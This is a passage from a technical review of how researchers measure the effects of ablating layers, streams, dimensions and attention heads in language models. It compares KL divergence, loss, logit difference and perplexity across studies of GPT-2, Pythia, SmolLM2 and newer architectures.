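| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in loss | 0 | 0.182 |
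| Perplexity ratio | 1 | 1.2 |
| Same top token | yes | yes |
| Change in logit difference, first token against second | +1.099 | −0.405 |
| Change in logit difference, first token against third | −1.099 | −0.405 |

A has eleven times the effect of B when measured by KL divergence, but only twice the effect when measured by total variation. Only B changes the loss, and neither ablation changes top-1 agreement. The logit difference for A depends on the comparison token. The ablation seems to improve the prediction when the comparison is with the second token, and to harm it by the same amount when the comparison is with the third.

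### Thresholds, floors and exponential scales

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where the measures disagree. They reason that every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of that stream apart from the final normalization, so a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount. However, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

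They illustrate this with patching (copying activations from one run into another) in GPT-2 Medium, on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The probability of the correct answer jumped at around layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. A measure based on the answer's rank jumped at around layer 15 and barely reflected the changes elsewhere. In general, when several components each contribute part of a prediction, rank and top-1 agreement attribute the whole prediction to the one that happens to push it over the threshold.

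*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the fractional drop in logit difference as its main measure and the share of flipped predictions as a secondary one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) also reports how often the top token stays the same after an intervention, along with output distortion in nats. Using both kinds of measure shows whether a large shift in the distribution changes the model's most likely next token.

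The logit difference can increase even when an intervention damages the model indiscriminately, because pushing the output toward a uniform distribution can lower the probability of a wrong answer that had been high. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 Small on corrupted indirect object prompts and restored one attention head's normal output at a time. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One such head lowered it by 0.022, which was within two standard deviations of the average effect over all heads, so the probability measure did not detect it. The logit difference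 and KL divergence both detected it.

The choice of measure can change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so large increases in loss produce enormous perplexities. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the numbers in a weight matrix into clusters and then randomizes the value that each cluster shares. When this scrambled the order of the values in one late layer of SmolLM2-135M, perplexity rose from 27.52 to 665,943, a factor of about 24,200. The equivalent rise in loss is 10.1 nats. Either measure shows that the layer is essential, but including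 it on a plot of perplexities would make the differences between all other layers hard to see.

Wietrzykowski scores layers by the percentage increase in perplexity, calling a layer "redundant" below 10% and "critical" from 100% upward. These cut-offs correspond to increases in cross-entropy of 0.095 and 0.693 nats. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the absolute change in perplexity for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and at every size an outlier exceeds 1,000. The paper mostly avoids distortion from these outliers because it uses rank correlations to compare its scores, and these depend only on the order of the components, not on how far apart their scores are.

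### Moving the output and improving it

KL divergence and loss are more closely related than the worked example suggests. In ablation A, the change in loss is 0 if the first token is correct, +1.099 if the second is, and −1.099 if the third is. Averaging these with the intact model's own probabilities as weights gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.220, which is the KL divergence. The definition guarantees this result:

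$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_i p_i\,(\ln p_i - \ln q_i)$$

The term in brackets is the change in loss if token $i$ is correct. KL divergence is therefore the average rise in loss if real text followed the intact model's probabilities exactly. The actual change in loss differs from this because the intact model's probabilities contain errors. Removing a component that makes those errors worse gives a positive KL divergence but a lower loss. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) draws a similar contrast between KL divergence, which is never negative, and logit difference, which can change in either direction.

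*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of such mixed effects in GPT-2 Small's head 10.7, an attention head in the eleventh layer (numbering starts at zero). When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the probability of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This helps when the repeated word would be wrong and hurts when it would be right. On ordinary web text, the head's direct effect was harmful on almost as many tokens as it was helpful, although it lowered the average loss. Helpful and harmful effects offset each other in the average loss, whereas KL divergence counts both as shifts in the prediction.

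Their main test shows how much the measure can matter. They replaced the head with a stripped-down version that could only suppress copying, and calculated how much of the head's direct effect this preserved:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model, first for the stripped-down head and then for complete mean ablation of its direct effect. By this measure, the intervention accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. Replacing KL with the average change in loss raised the figure to 82%, but using the average absolute change in loss lowered it to 45%.

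McDougall and colleagues attribute part of the difference to correct tokens that the model gives a very low probability. If an ablation lowers such a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats if the other tokens keep their proportions. The stripped-down head misses many of these changes because it acts only on tokens that already have a high predicted probability.

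Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, distinguish two properties of single connections. Effectiveness is the size of a connection's effect on the output, which they estimate in nats of KL divergence. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the connection. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices, approximating the MLP, to obtain about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the strength of a direct connection between two parts of the computation.

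Some of these connections are interference, meaning that they are irrelevant or harmful and seem to exist because the model has to fit many connections into a narrow residual stream. For example, the strongest direct connection from the input token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this connection, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", and the small effect it has is harmful.

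Across 1,111 sampled connections, those with the lowest KL scores had almost no helpfulness, those with the highest were all helpful, and those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful. A very large KL score was therefore good evidence that a connection was helpful in this model, but a moderate score could not be used to tell whether it was helpful or harmful. This may not carry over to layer rankings in models with 100 million parameters or more, because a layer combines many connections and its KL score can include both helpful and harmful effects.

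### The Fisher approximation

Rerunning the model once for each of 331 million connections would be far too expensive, so Turner and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from a formula. Let $a_i$ be the change in the logit of token $i$. Substituting the softmax into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression, and for small changes it reduces to half the variance of $a$ under the intact distribution:

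$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{a_i} - \sum_i p_i a_i \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_P(a) = \tfrac12\, a^{\top} F a, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the logits. There is no first-order term because KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero because softmax ignores such a shift. If only logit $j$ changes, by $a_j$, the formula becomes $\tfrac12 p_j(1-p_j)a_j^2$. The same change in a logit therefore shifts the distribution most when the token's probability is 0.5, and very little when it is near 0 or 1.

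For ablations A and B, the approximation gives 0.217 and 0.0197, compared with exact values of 0.220 and 0.0201. It is inaccurate for large changes because $F$ describes the sensitivity only at the starting distribution. Suppose an ablation raises the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001 by 10. The formula gives 0.05 nats, but the exact value is 3.13, because the token becomes the most likely one and the distribution becomes far more sensitive to its logit. For an ablation that lowers the logit of a token with a probability of 0.6 by 10, the formula gives 12 nats and the exact value is 5.08. The second change is therefore 240 times as large as the first according to the approximation, but only about 1.6 times as large according to the exact values.

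A similar formula applies to a small change $\delta$ in the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} F_h\, \delta, \qquad F_h = J^{\top} F J$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to small changes in the stream. Because the later layers are nonlinear, $J$ itself changes as the stream moves, which adds a second source of error. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* states that the error grows with the cube of the size of $\delta$. The paper uses the expansion for small amounts of added noise, but measures the KL divergence directly when it removes whole groups of directions from the stream.

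Removing a whole component is a large change of this kind. When a layer is removed, $\delta$ is the negative of everything the layer wrote, and later attention weights and MLP neurons may respond differently without it. Even for single connections, Turner and colleagues had to handle some nonlinearities exactly. If a connection keeps a feature (a unit in their approximation of the MLP) switched off, a linear estimate gives the connection no effect, although removing the connection could switch the feature on. For a model with 12 or 30 layers, the approximation saves little computation, since one forward pass per removed layer gives the exact divergence on a text.

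### Averaging over tokens and prompts

A single position gives little information about a component, so researchers average over many. Timkey and van Schijndel used 10,000 next-token distributions for each dimension they ablated. Averaging matters even more for loss than for KL divergence. In the worked example, the change in loss for ablation A could be 0, +1.099 or −1.099 at a given position, depending on which word comes next in the text, while the KL divergence is 0.220 in every case.

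The averages can still depend on a small share of the tokens. In McDougall and colleagues' data, the 5% of tokens where the head had its greatest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. Suppose one ablation changes every token by 0.05 nats, while another changes 1% of tokens by 10 nats and no others. The second has the higher mean, 0.1 nats against 0.05, but its median is zero. The mean is useful for questions about total damage and the median for questions about typical text. Reporting percentiles next to the mean shows whether a component has a small effect on many tokens or a large effect on a few. McDougall and colleagues did this by sorting tokens into 100 groups by the size of the head's effect.

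Tokens that the intact model predicts with near certainty tend to add little to the average. *Learning to Infer* proves that if no logit changes by more than $c$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) \le e^{2c}\,\big(1 - \max_i p_i\big)$$

If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and no logit moves by more than 1, the divergence is at most 0.074 nats, so a component can write a substantial vector at such a position and still get a low score. Text with many predictable tokens, such as boilerplate or repeated phrases, lowers the average, so two studies that use different texts may report different absolute scores for the same ablation.

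Texts of unequal length raise a further question of weighting. If an ablation has an average KL of 0.1 nats on a text of 900 tokens and 0.5 nats on a text of 100 tokens, the average over all tokens is 0.14, but the average of the two texts is 0.3. The first is closer to a measure of the effect on a typical token, the second to the effect on a typical prompt. (When a researcher changes only one position, causal masking also fills the average with zeros from all earlier positions.)

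Smaller effects take more text to measure. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate how helpful each sampled connection was, because most connections raise the loss on some batches of text and lower it on others. Removing an entire layer usually has a much larger effect, and showing that the layer matters takes far less text. Two layers with similar scores are harder to rank, particularly if a few tokens dominate both averages.

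### Using the same text for both models

All of these comparisons require both models to be given the same tokens, because a difference in input would add to the score. Even two identical copies of an unablated model would get a positive KL score if each were given a different random sample of text the model had generated.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* averages the KL divergence over the tokens of the intact model's response, leaving out the prompt. There is a mathematical reason for choosing the intact model's text. If $P$ and $Q$ now stand for the probabilities of complete responses of $T$ tokens, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

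$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x_{1:T}) \Vert Q(x_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \Vert Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The expectation is over text sampled from the intact model, so adding up the divergences at each token gives an unbiased estimate of how far apart the intact and ablated models are over whole responses. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased if the intact model always picks its most likely token instead of sampling.

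Running the original and ablated models on the same text does not show how the ablated model's errors might compound in normal use, when its context includes its own earlier mistakes. To learn how the ablated model writes, a researcher has to let it generate freely and judge the text by some other standard, such as accuracy on a benchmark.

Measuring loss also requires text that the model did not write, such as the web pages McDougall and colleagues used. If the intact model generated the text by sampling, its own choices count as the correct tokens. The average change in loss then estimates the KL divergence and cannot show that removing a component improves the predictions.

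## Experiments that remove whole layers or the residual stream

"Residual ablation" is an ambiguous term, because researchers can use it for layer removal or for stream removal. Let $r_l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$, at all positions, and let $f_l$ be what the layer adds to it:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + f_l(r_{l-1})$$

Let $r_l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$. Layer removal sets $r_l = r_{l-1}$, and stream removal sets $r_l$ to a replacement $v$. In GPT-2 Small, removing layer 6 deletes 13 of the 157 terms in the final stream, while removing the stream after layer 6 deletes 79. Layer removal can show which layers a model depends on most, but the architecture alone prevents stream removal at every position from showing this.

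### Replacing the stream with another prompt's

The layers after layer $l$ get all their information about the prompt from the stream. The prediction for a prompt $x$ is therefore a function of $r_l(x)$, whichever layer one picks:

$$M(x) = F_l\big(r_l(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } l$$

Here $F_l$ stands for everything the model computes after layer $l$, including the final normalization and the unembedding. Suppose a researcher runs the model on $x$ and, after layer $l$, overwrites the stream at every position with the stream from another prompt $x'$ of the same length. The output is then

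$$F_l\big(r_l(x')\big) = M(x')$$

and its KL divergence from the original is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(x)\,\|\,M(x'))$, which doesn't depend on $l$. If $x$ is "The capital of France is" and $x'$ is "The capital of Italy is", the model gives its ordinary prediction for Italy whether the replacement happens after layer 1 or layer 11. The layer ranking is flat by construction. The experiment is still useful as a check on the code, since any slope in the curve must come from an error. Differences between layers can appear only if the replacement leaves part of the stream alone, for example by changing a single position.

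### Replacing the stream with a constant

With zeros or averages, the curve need not be flat, but its slope has little to do with what the layers contribute. Let $X$ be a random prompt of fixed length, $P_X$ the intact model's next-token distribution for it, and $\bar P$ the average of $P_X$ over prompts. A constant $v$ erases all differences between prompts, so the ablated model returns the same distribution, $Q_l = F_l(v)$, for every one of them. Splitting the logarithm at $\bar P$ gives

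$$\mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X \| Q_l) = \mathbb{E}_X \sum_i P_X(i)\left[\ln\frac{P_X(i)}{\bar P(i)} + \ln\frac{\bar P(i)}{Q_l(i)}\right]$$

In the second part, $P_X(i)$ is only a weight, and averaging over prompts turns it into $\bar P(i)$. The mean KL divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X \| Q_l) = I(X;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \| Q_l)$$

where $Y$ is a token drawn from the intact model's prediction. $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information between the context and the predicted token, or how much the context tells the model about what comes next. It is a property of the intact model and the texts, so it is the same at every layer. Only the KL divergence between the average output and the ablated output can vary.

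As an example, take two equally common prompts and a vocabulary of two tokens. The intact model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one prompt and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, so the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If zeroing the stream after layer 3 makes the model output (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.368. If zeroing it after layer 9 gives (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.591. Layer 9 ranks higher by 0.223 nats, but only because layers 10 to 12 happen to turn a zero vector into an uneven prediction. In Li and Janson's terms, the mutual information is the unavoidable effect of deletion, and any difference between layers comes from how the later layers process the replacement.

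Holding the text length fixed matters only if the constant differs between positions, as an average computed separately for each position would. If every position has the same vector, each attention head averages identical value vectors and gets the same result whatever its attention weights are. The model then makes the same prediction at every position, for texts of any length.

In some small models, zeroing the residual stream gives exactly the same KL divergence at every layer. SmolLM2-135M follows the Llama design, which has no bias terms, so a zero stream stays zero through every later normalization, attention module and MLP. All logits are then zero, and each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary gets the same probability. The KL divergence is $\ln 49{,}152 \approx 10.8$ nats minus the entropy of the original prediction. GPT-2 has bias terms, so its output can depend on the layer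 where the stream is zeroed.

Removing the stream is still useful as a baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders, networks that compress the stream and rebuild it, by inserting the rebuilt version into a language model. Its baseline for a stream with no useful content is the batch average, because zeros would exaggerate the damage. The decomposition supports that choice, since an average will often bring the ablated output closer to $\bar P$. The paper also suggests that zeros can destabilize rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. That can't explain the damage in a Llama-style model with zeros at every position, because those vectors are zero and rotating them changes nothing.

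### A study of ambiguous words

The methods section of *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* describes zeroing "individual layer residual stream activations", which suggests that the ablation removes the residual stream. The paper's results don't fit that description if the zeros covered every position.

The experiment uses pairs of sentences in which a word such as "bank" has different meanings. For each ablated layer, it measures how much of the difference between the two sentences disappears over the following layers, using the distance between the word's representations and the KL divergence between the next-token predictions. If the ablation set the whole residual stream to zero, later computations would be identical for both sentences, and 100% of the difference would disappear whichever layer was ablated. In GPT-2 Small,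 the representations lost nearly all their separation when the ablated layer was in the first half of the model, but only 10% to 11% when it was one of the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the representations lost only 4% to 14% of their separation at any depth, while the predictions lost 95% to 100% of their divergence.

The zeros must therefore have left some information in place, and the methods section doesn't specify which positions were zeroed. The score also differs from the usual one. An ablation could drastically change both predictions in different ways and still count as harmless if it preserved the KL divergence between them. The authors contrast their model-specific profiles with the common pattern that Lad and colleagues found across model families. The two experiments removed different things and measured different effects, so the contrast isn't strong evidence against a common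 pattern in layer removal. The ambiguity study also left the first two to four layers intact, including the one whose removal does the most damage.

### Removing and swapping layers in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad and colleagues tested every layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They removed one layer at a time and, in a separate experiment, swapped two neighbouring layers. For each change they recorded the KL divergence from the intact model and the share of positions where the most likely token stayed the same. Three benchmarks (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA) showed a similar trend.

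A swap tests something different from a removal, because both layers still run. To a first approximation, the stream after a swap differs from the normal one by

$$J_l\, f_{l+1} - J_{l+1}\, f_l$$

where $f_l$ and $f_{l+1}$ are what the two layers would write if they both read the stream as it stood before the pair, and $J_l$ and $J_{l+1}$ describe how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The difference is small if neither layer reacts much to what the other writes. Removing layer $l$ also deletes $f_l$ itself.

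The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions under these interventions. This range must exclude the first layer, because removing or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Middle layers were far more robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than removing one. Damage rose again towards the final layers. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as bad as disturbing the first, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

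The models are "robust" only in a relative sense. At the lower end of the range, removing a single layer changed the most likely token at more than a quarter of positions. Removing one layer is also a larger change to some models than to others, since GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. A curve plotted against relative depth doesn't show this difference.

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness to the residual stream, which lets several paths contribute to the same prediction, and suggest that self-repair by later layers may also contribute. They take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some neighbouring layers can work in either order, though they want more experiments to test this.

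A layer may also behave differently after being moved. Lad and colleagues compared each module's output before and after a swap in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of the network, a relocated MLP's output was closer to that of the layer it had replaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, MLP outputs stayed much the same regardless of position. A middle layer's contribution therefore depends partly on the residual stream it receives, so a removal score describes the layer only in its usual place.

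### What the damage at the first layer means

Removing the first layer made the output very uncertain, with probability spread over many tokens instead of always concentrated on the same one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. They say it depends only on the current token and translates it into the form the other layers use. Strictly, only the first MLP in Pythia depends on the current token alone, since GPT-2's first MLP also receives context through attention.

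Lad and colleagues add that without the first layer, the rest of the network cannot access its immediate context. But removing the layer leaves the embedding in the stream, so the second layer still receives the identity of every token, though not in the form the later layers learned to use. Much of the damage may therefore come from giving these layers unfamiliar input, an effect that makes zero ablation hard to interpret. They chose zeros over averages to keep removals comparable with swaps. Replacing the first layer's output with its average would show how much of the damage comes from losing the constant part of that output.

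Results from larger models mostly agree about the first layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed single layers from the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B and found that, for 21 of the 31 layers it could test, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. Removing the first layer was again catastrophic, while removing layer 12 (counting from 0) had the smallest effect, an increase of 0.22 points.

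The pattern at the end of the network is less consistent. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removes one component from one layer at a time in Qwen and Falcon models that combine attention with components that need less compute. Accuracy fell most when the removed component was in an early or middle layer, including several mid-depth attention layers in the Falcon model, while late components generally mattered less. However, accuracy on the two multiple-choice benchmarks used does not reflect most changes in the next-token distribution.

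### Do the removals support four stages?

On the basis of these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work through four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Effect of removing a layer | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining neighbouring tokens into words and names | Catastrophic at the first layer | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
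| Feature engineering | Building up meanings that depend on context | Small | Word senses are easiest to read from the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning those meanings into candidate next tokens | Small | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Suppressing poor candidates | Larger at the end | Neurons that suppress tokens become common and MLP outputs grow |

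The removal data alone show at most three zones: a fragile start, a robust middle and a more sensitive end. The proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies inside the robust middle, where the removal curve has no break. The data also don't show what each zone does. The severe damage from removing the first layer is equally consistent with detokenization and a simple change of format, and it provides little evidence about the other early layers that supposedly help join tokens.

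Lad and colleagues based the boundary in the middle on other measurements. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream, to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream after an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions stayed very uncertain until about halfway through the layers and then became steadily more confident. Word meanings therefore seem to be available before the model's next-token prediction becomes confident.

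Their count of "prediction neurons", MLP neurons whose output weights strongly promote a small set of tokens, shows a similar shift. These neurons begin to appear near the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of the model's depth, after which neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. The count is based on weights, so it doesn't measure how much these neurons affect the output on real text. Probes were also trained to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This supports the idea that prediction neurons work as an ensemble, though a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use.

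Some of the evidence for sharpening comes from an intervention in which Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the output more confident, while repeating an earlier block had less of this effect. This shows that late layers can sharpen a prediction, but not that losing this sharpening is why removing them does damage, since a late removal also leaves few layers that could compensate.

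The stages are therefore a plausible summary of several kinds of evidence, of which layer removal is the least specific. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and note that one layer can take part in several stages and that individual tokens may not follow the average path.

### A fragile ranking in SmolLM2-135M

Wietrzykowski ranked all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, numbered 0 to 29, without removing any of them. He replaced the weights of each layer with the average of its neighbours' weights:

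$$W_l \leftarrow \tfrac12\,(W_{l-1} + W_{l+1})$$

He then measured perplexity on ten English sentences, where the intact model scored 22.60. In a second experiment he added random noise to the weights of 13 layers, with a standard deviation half that of the weights themselves. The table gives both results for ten of these layers, with the changes in loss calculated from his perplexities:

| Layer | Perplexity change after averaging | Loss change (nats) | Perplexity after noise | Loss change (nats) |
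|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 38.6 | +0.54 |
| 1 | +2,737.1% | +3.35 | 54.7 | +0.88 |
| 8 | +2,395.6% | +3.22 | 58.4 | +0.95 |
| 10 | +9,870.7% | +4.60 | 58.7 | +0.95 |
| 11 | +63,419.2% | +6.45 | 4,323.4 | +5.25 |
| 14 | +5.0% | +0.05 | 19.4 | −0.15 |
| 17 | −0.6% | −0.01 | 18.5 | −0.20 |
| 24 | +115.2% | +0.77 | 26.8 | +0.17 |
| 27 | +134.8% | +0.85 | 27.7 | +0.20 |
| 29 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 1,289.2 | +4.04 |

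The scores for layers 0 and 29 are almost certainly artefacts. Each layer has a neighbour on only one side, so the formula is undefined for it, and a change of exactly 0.0% suggests that the code left both layers unchanged. The ranking still lists both as "redundant". In the noise test, layer 29 was the second most sensitive of the 13 layers, with perplexity rising from 22.6 to 1,289.

The error may have affected a later experiment. Wietrzykowski tried to remove the nine layers labelled redundant by multiplying their weights by zero, and perplexity rose to 15.5 million. He infers that redundant layers make small but indispensable corrections. A simpler explanation is that the nine include the first and last layers, which his test had never assessed. Guessing uniformly among the 49,152 tokens would give a perplexity of only 49,152, so the damaged model must have strongly favoured wrong tokens.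 Multiplying the weights by 0.9 raised perplexity far less, by 19% according to the paper's results table but 49% according to its abstract.

Neighbour averaging is also a harsher replacement than it sounds. Wietrzykowski found that the change in weights from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.5 with the change that follows it. He interprets this as an oscillation, in which each layer partly undoes what the previous one did. But unrelated weights would give the same figure. If each layer's weights are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

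$$\mathrm{Corr}(W_{l+1}-W_l,\; W_{l+2}-W_{l+1}) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\tfrac12$$

The minus sign arises because $W_{l+1}$ enters the two differences with opposite signs. If neighbouring layers do have unrelated weights, their average does not resemble the layer it replaces, and its entries are only about 71% as large as usual. The procedure would then substitute an unrelated, weaker layer, and the score would combine the loss of the original layer with the effect of whatever the substitute writes. Noise at half the standard deviation is much milder, because the altered weights keep a correlation of about 0.89 with the originals. Layer 29's score of 0.0% is even less credible because such mild noise did so much damage there.

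Despite these problems, the averaging and noise tests ranked the layers in a similar order, except at the two ends. The published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.57 over all 13 layers, which rises to 0.96 without layers 0 and 29. Layer 11 comes first in both tests, so it probably matters a great deal to this model on these sentences. But both tests used the same ten sentences, so their agreement can't show whether the order would hold on other text.

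The small differences are much less reliable. Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" that harm the model. But averaging the weights of layer 14 raised the loss, and averaging the weights of layer 17 lowered it by only 0.006 nats, too little to distinguish from chance with ten sentences. Adding noise to either layer improved the model, but so did adding noise to layer 5, which he doesn't class as an anti-layer.

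It is also unclear why layer 11 of SmolLM2 has such an extreme score when the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia are robust. SmolLM2 may have a critical layer about a third of the way through, or deleting the layer may do less damage than giving it the wrong weights. Deleting layer 11 and measuring the KL divergence on a large sample of ordinary text would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Removing one dimension or direction of the stream

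Removing only part of the residual stream does not produce the flat ranking, because the rest of the stream still varies with the prompt. What such an experiment measures depends on which part is removed, and sometimes on where in the computation the removal takes effect.

Timkey and van Schijndel ablated GPT-2's 768 residual stream dimensions one at a time in each of the last four layers. Three dimensions had such large values in the final layer that they dominated the cosine similarity between any two tokens' vectors, yet ablating them barely changed the next-token distribution.

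However, they left the stream itself unchanged and set the layer normalization's scale and shift to zero for the chosen dimension, which hides it from the components that read the normalized vector. The normalization still uses the dimension when it computes the vector's average and overall size. Deleting a very large value from the stream would shrink that size and magnify all the other dimensions. The finding that these dimensions hardly matter therefore applies only to what the model reads from them directly, and doesn't show whether GPT-2 relies on them to control the scale of the other dimensions.

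A dimension is one coordinate of the stream, but a researcher can also delete any other direction $w$, usually one that a probe has learned to read:

$$r \leftarrow r - \frac{w^{\top} r}{w^{\top} w}\, w$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this to Pythia and to Mamba, a model without attention, on small formal tasks such as parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones). On parity, deleting a single direction had no effect, although the full residual stream at the same place almost determined the answer. The model evidently held the information in more than one direction, so a near-zero score from deleting one direction doesn't show that the layer's stream is unimportant.

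In the same experiments, the deletion did the most damage at a different depth from the one where a probe was most accurate, and this held for every pretrained model tested. On a bracket-matching task, the damage peaked in an earlier layer than the probe's accuracy. The paper concludes that a sweep of this kind measures how easily one can disturb the linear format of a layer's information and doesn't locate the computation.

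### Removing one of several parallel streams

Some recent architectures have several residual streams side by side, which makes "stream ablation" ambiguous in yet another way. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of 781 million parameters with four streams that exchange information through learned mixing matrices. They zeroed two streams after one layer, measured the KL divergence, and then restored one of the two from a stored run. They report the share of the damage that this removes:

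$$\text{recovery}(+i,-j) = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ \text{with only } j \text{ zeroed}}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ \text{with } i \text{ and } j \text{ zeroed}}$$

Restoring stream $i$ leaves only stream $j$ at zero, so the recovery figures also measure the effect of zeroing a single stream. With streams 1 and 3 both at zero, restoring stream 3 recovered 82.4% of the divergence on average over layers, while restoring stream 1 recovered 66.6%. Zeroing stream 1 alone therefore caused about 18% of the divergence that zeroing both caused, and zeroing stream 3 alone caused about 33%. The model depends more on stream 3, even though the two streams held similar representations.

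The mixing matrices normally depend on the input, but Peng and colleagues froze them at their values from the intact run. The damaged model therefore couldn't reroute information around the missing streams, and the scores might have been different if it could. The model was also fairly weak. It answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so they measured KL divergence instead of factual accuracy.

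In *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)*, Sorensen, Brock and colleagues (2026) applied mean ablation to single streams in another new design, which repeatedly updates 8 to 32 streams. Removing one stream gave a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.23 nats in the 8-stream version and 0.01 to 0.11 nats in a larger version with 16 streams. Sorensen and colleagues take the lower average as a sign that influence is spread over more streams, but a smaller effect is expected anyway because each stream is a smaller share of that model. For the 32-stream version, they add up the individual scores and attribute about half of the total impact to nine streams. KL divergences don't add up in this way, so the share only roughly describes how uneven the scores are.

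Neither study gives a layer ranking for models such as GPT-2. The models in both studies have parallel streams that run through every layer, and removing one leaves the others to carry information forward. GPT-2 has a single stream, so the nearest equivalent would be to remove a group of its dimensions.

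## Experiments that remove attention heads and MLP blocks

Michel, Levy and Neubig showed in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) that a trained model can lose many of its attention heads without performing worse overall. Huang cautions in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) that a head that is easy to prune may still have a specific function in particular tasks.

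Removing a layer takes out both its attention and its MLP, so the result doesn't show which one a prediction depended on. Studies that remove them separately often report that MLPs matter more, but how well this holds depends on whether they compare the MLP with one head or with the whole attention module.

### Switching off one head or one module

The 12 heads in a GPT-2 Small layer share one output matrix, $W_O$:

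$$\text{Attn} = [z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_{12}]\,W_O + b_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{h} + b_O$$

Here $z_h$ holds the 64 numbers from head $h$, $W_O^h$ is the block of $W_O$ that multiplies them, and $b_O$ is a fixed bias vector. To remove head $h$, a researcher sets $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The zeroing must come first because standard code computes the whole sum in one step, and each of the 768 results contains a term from every head.

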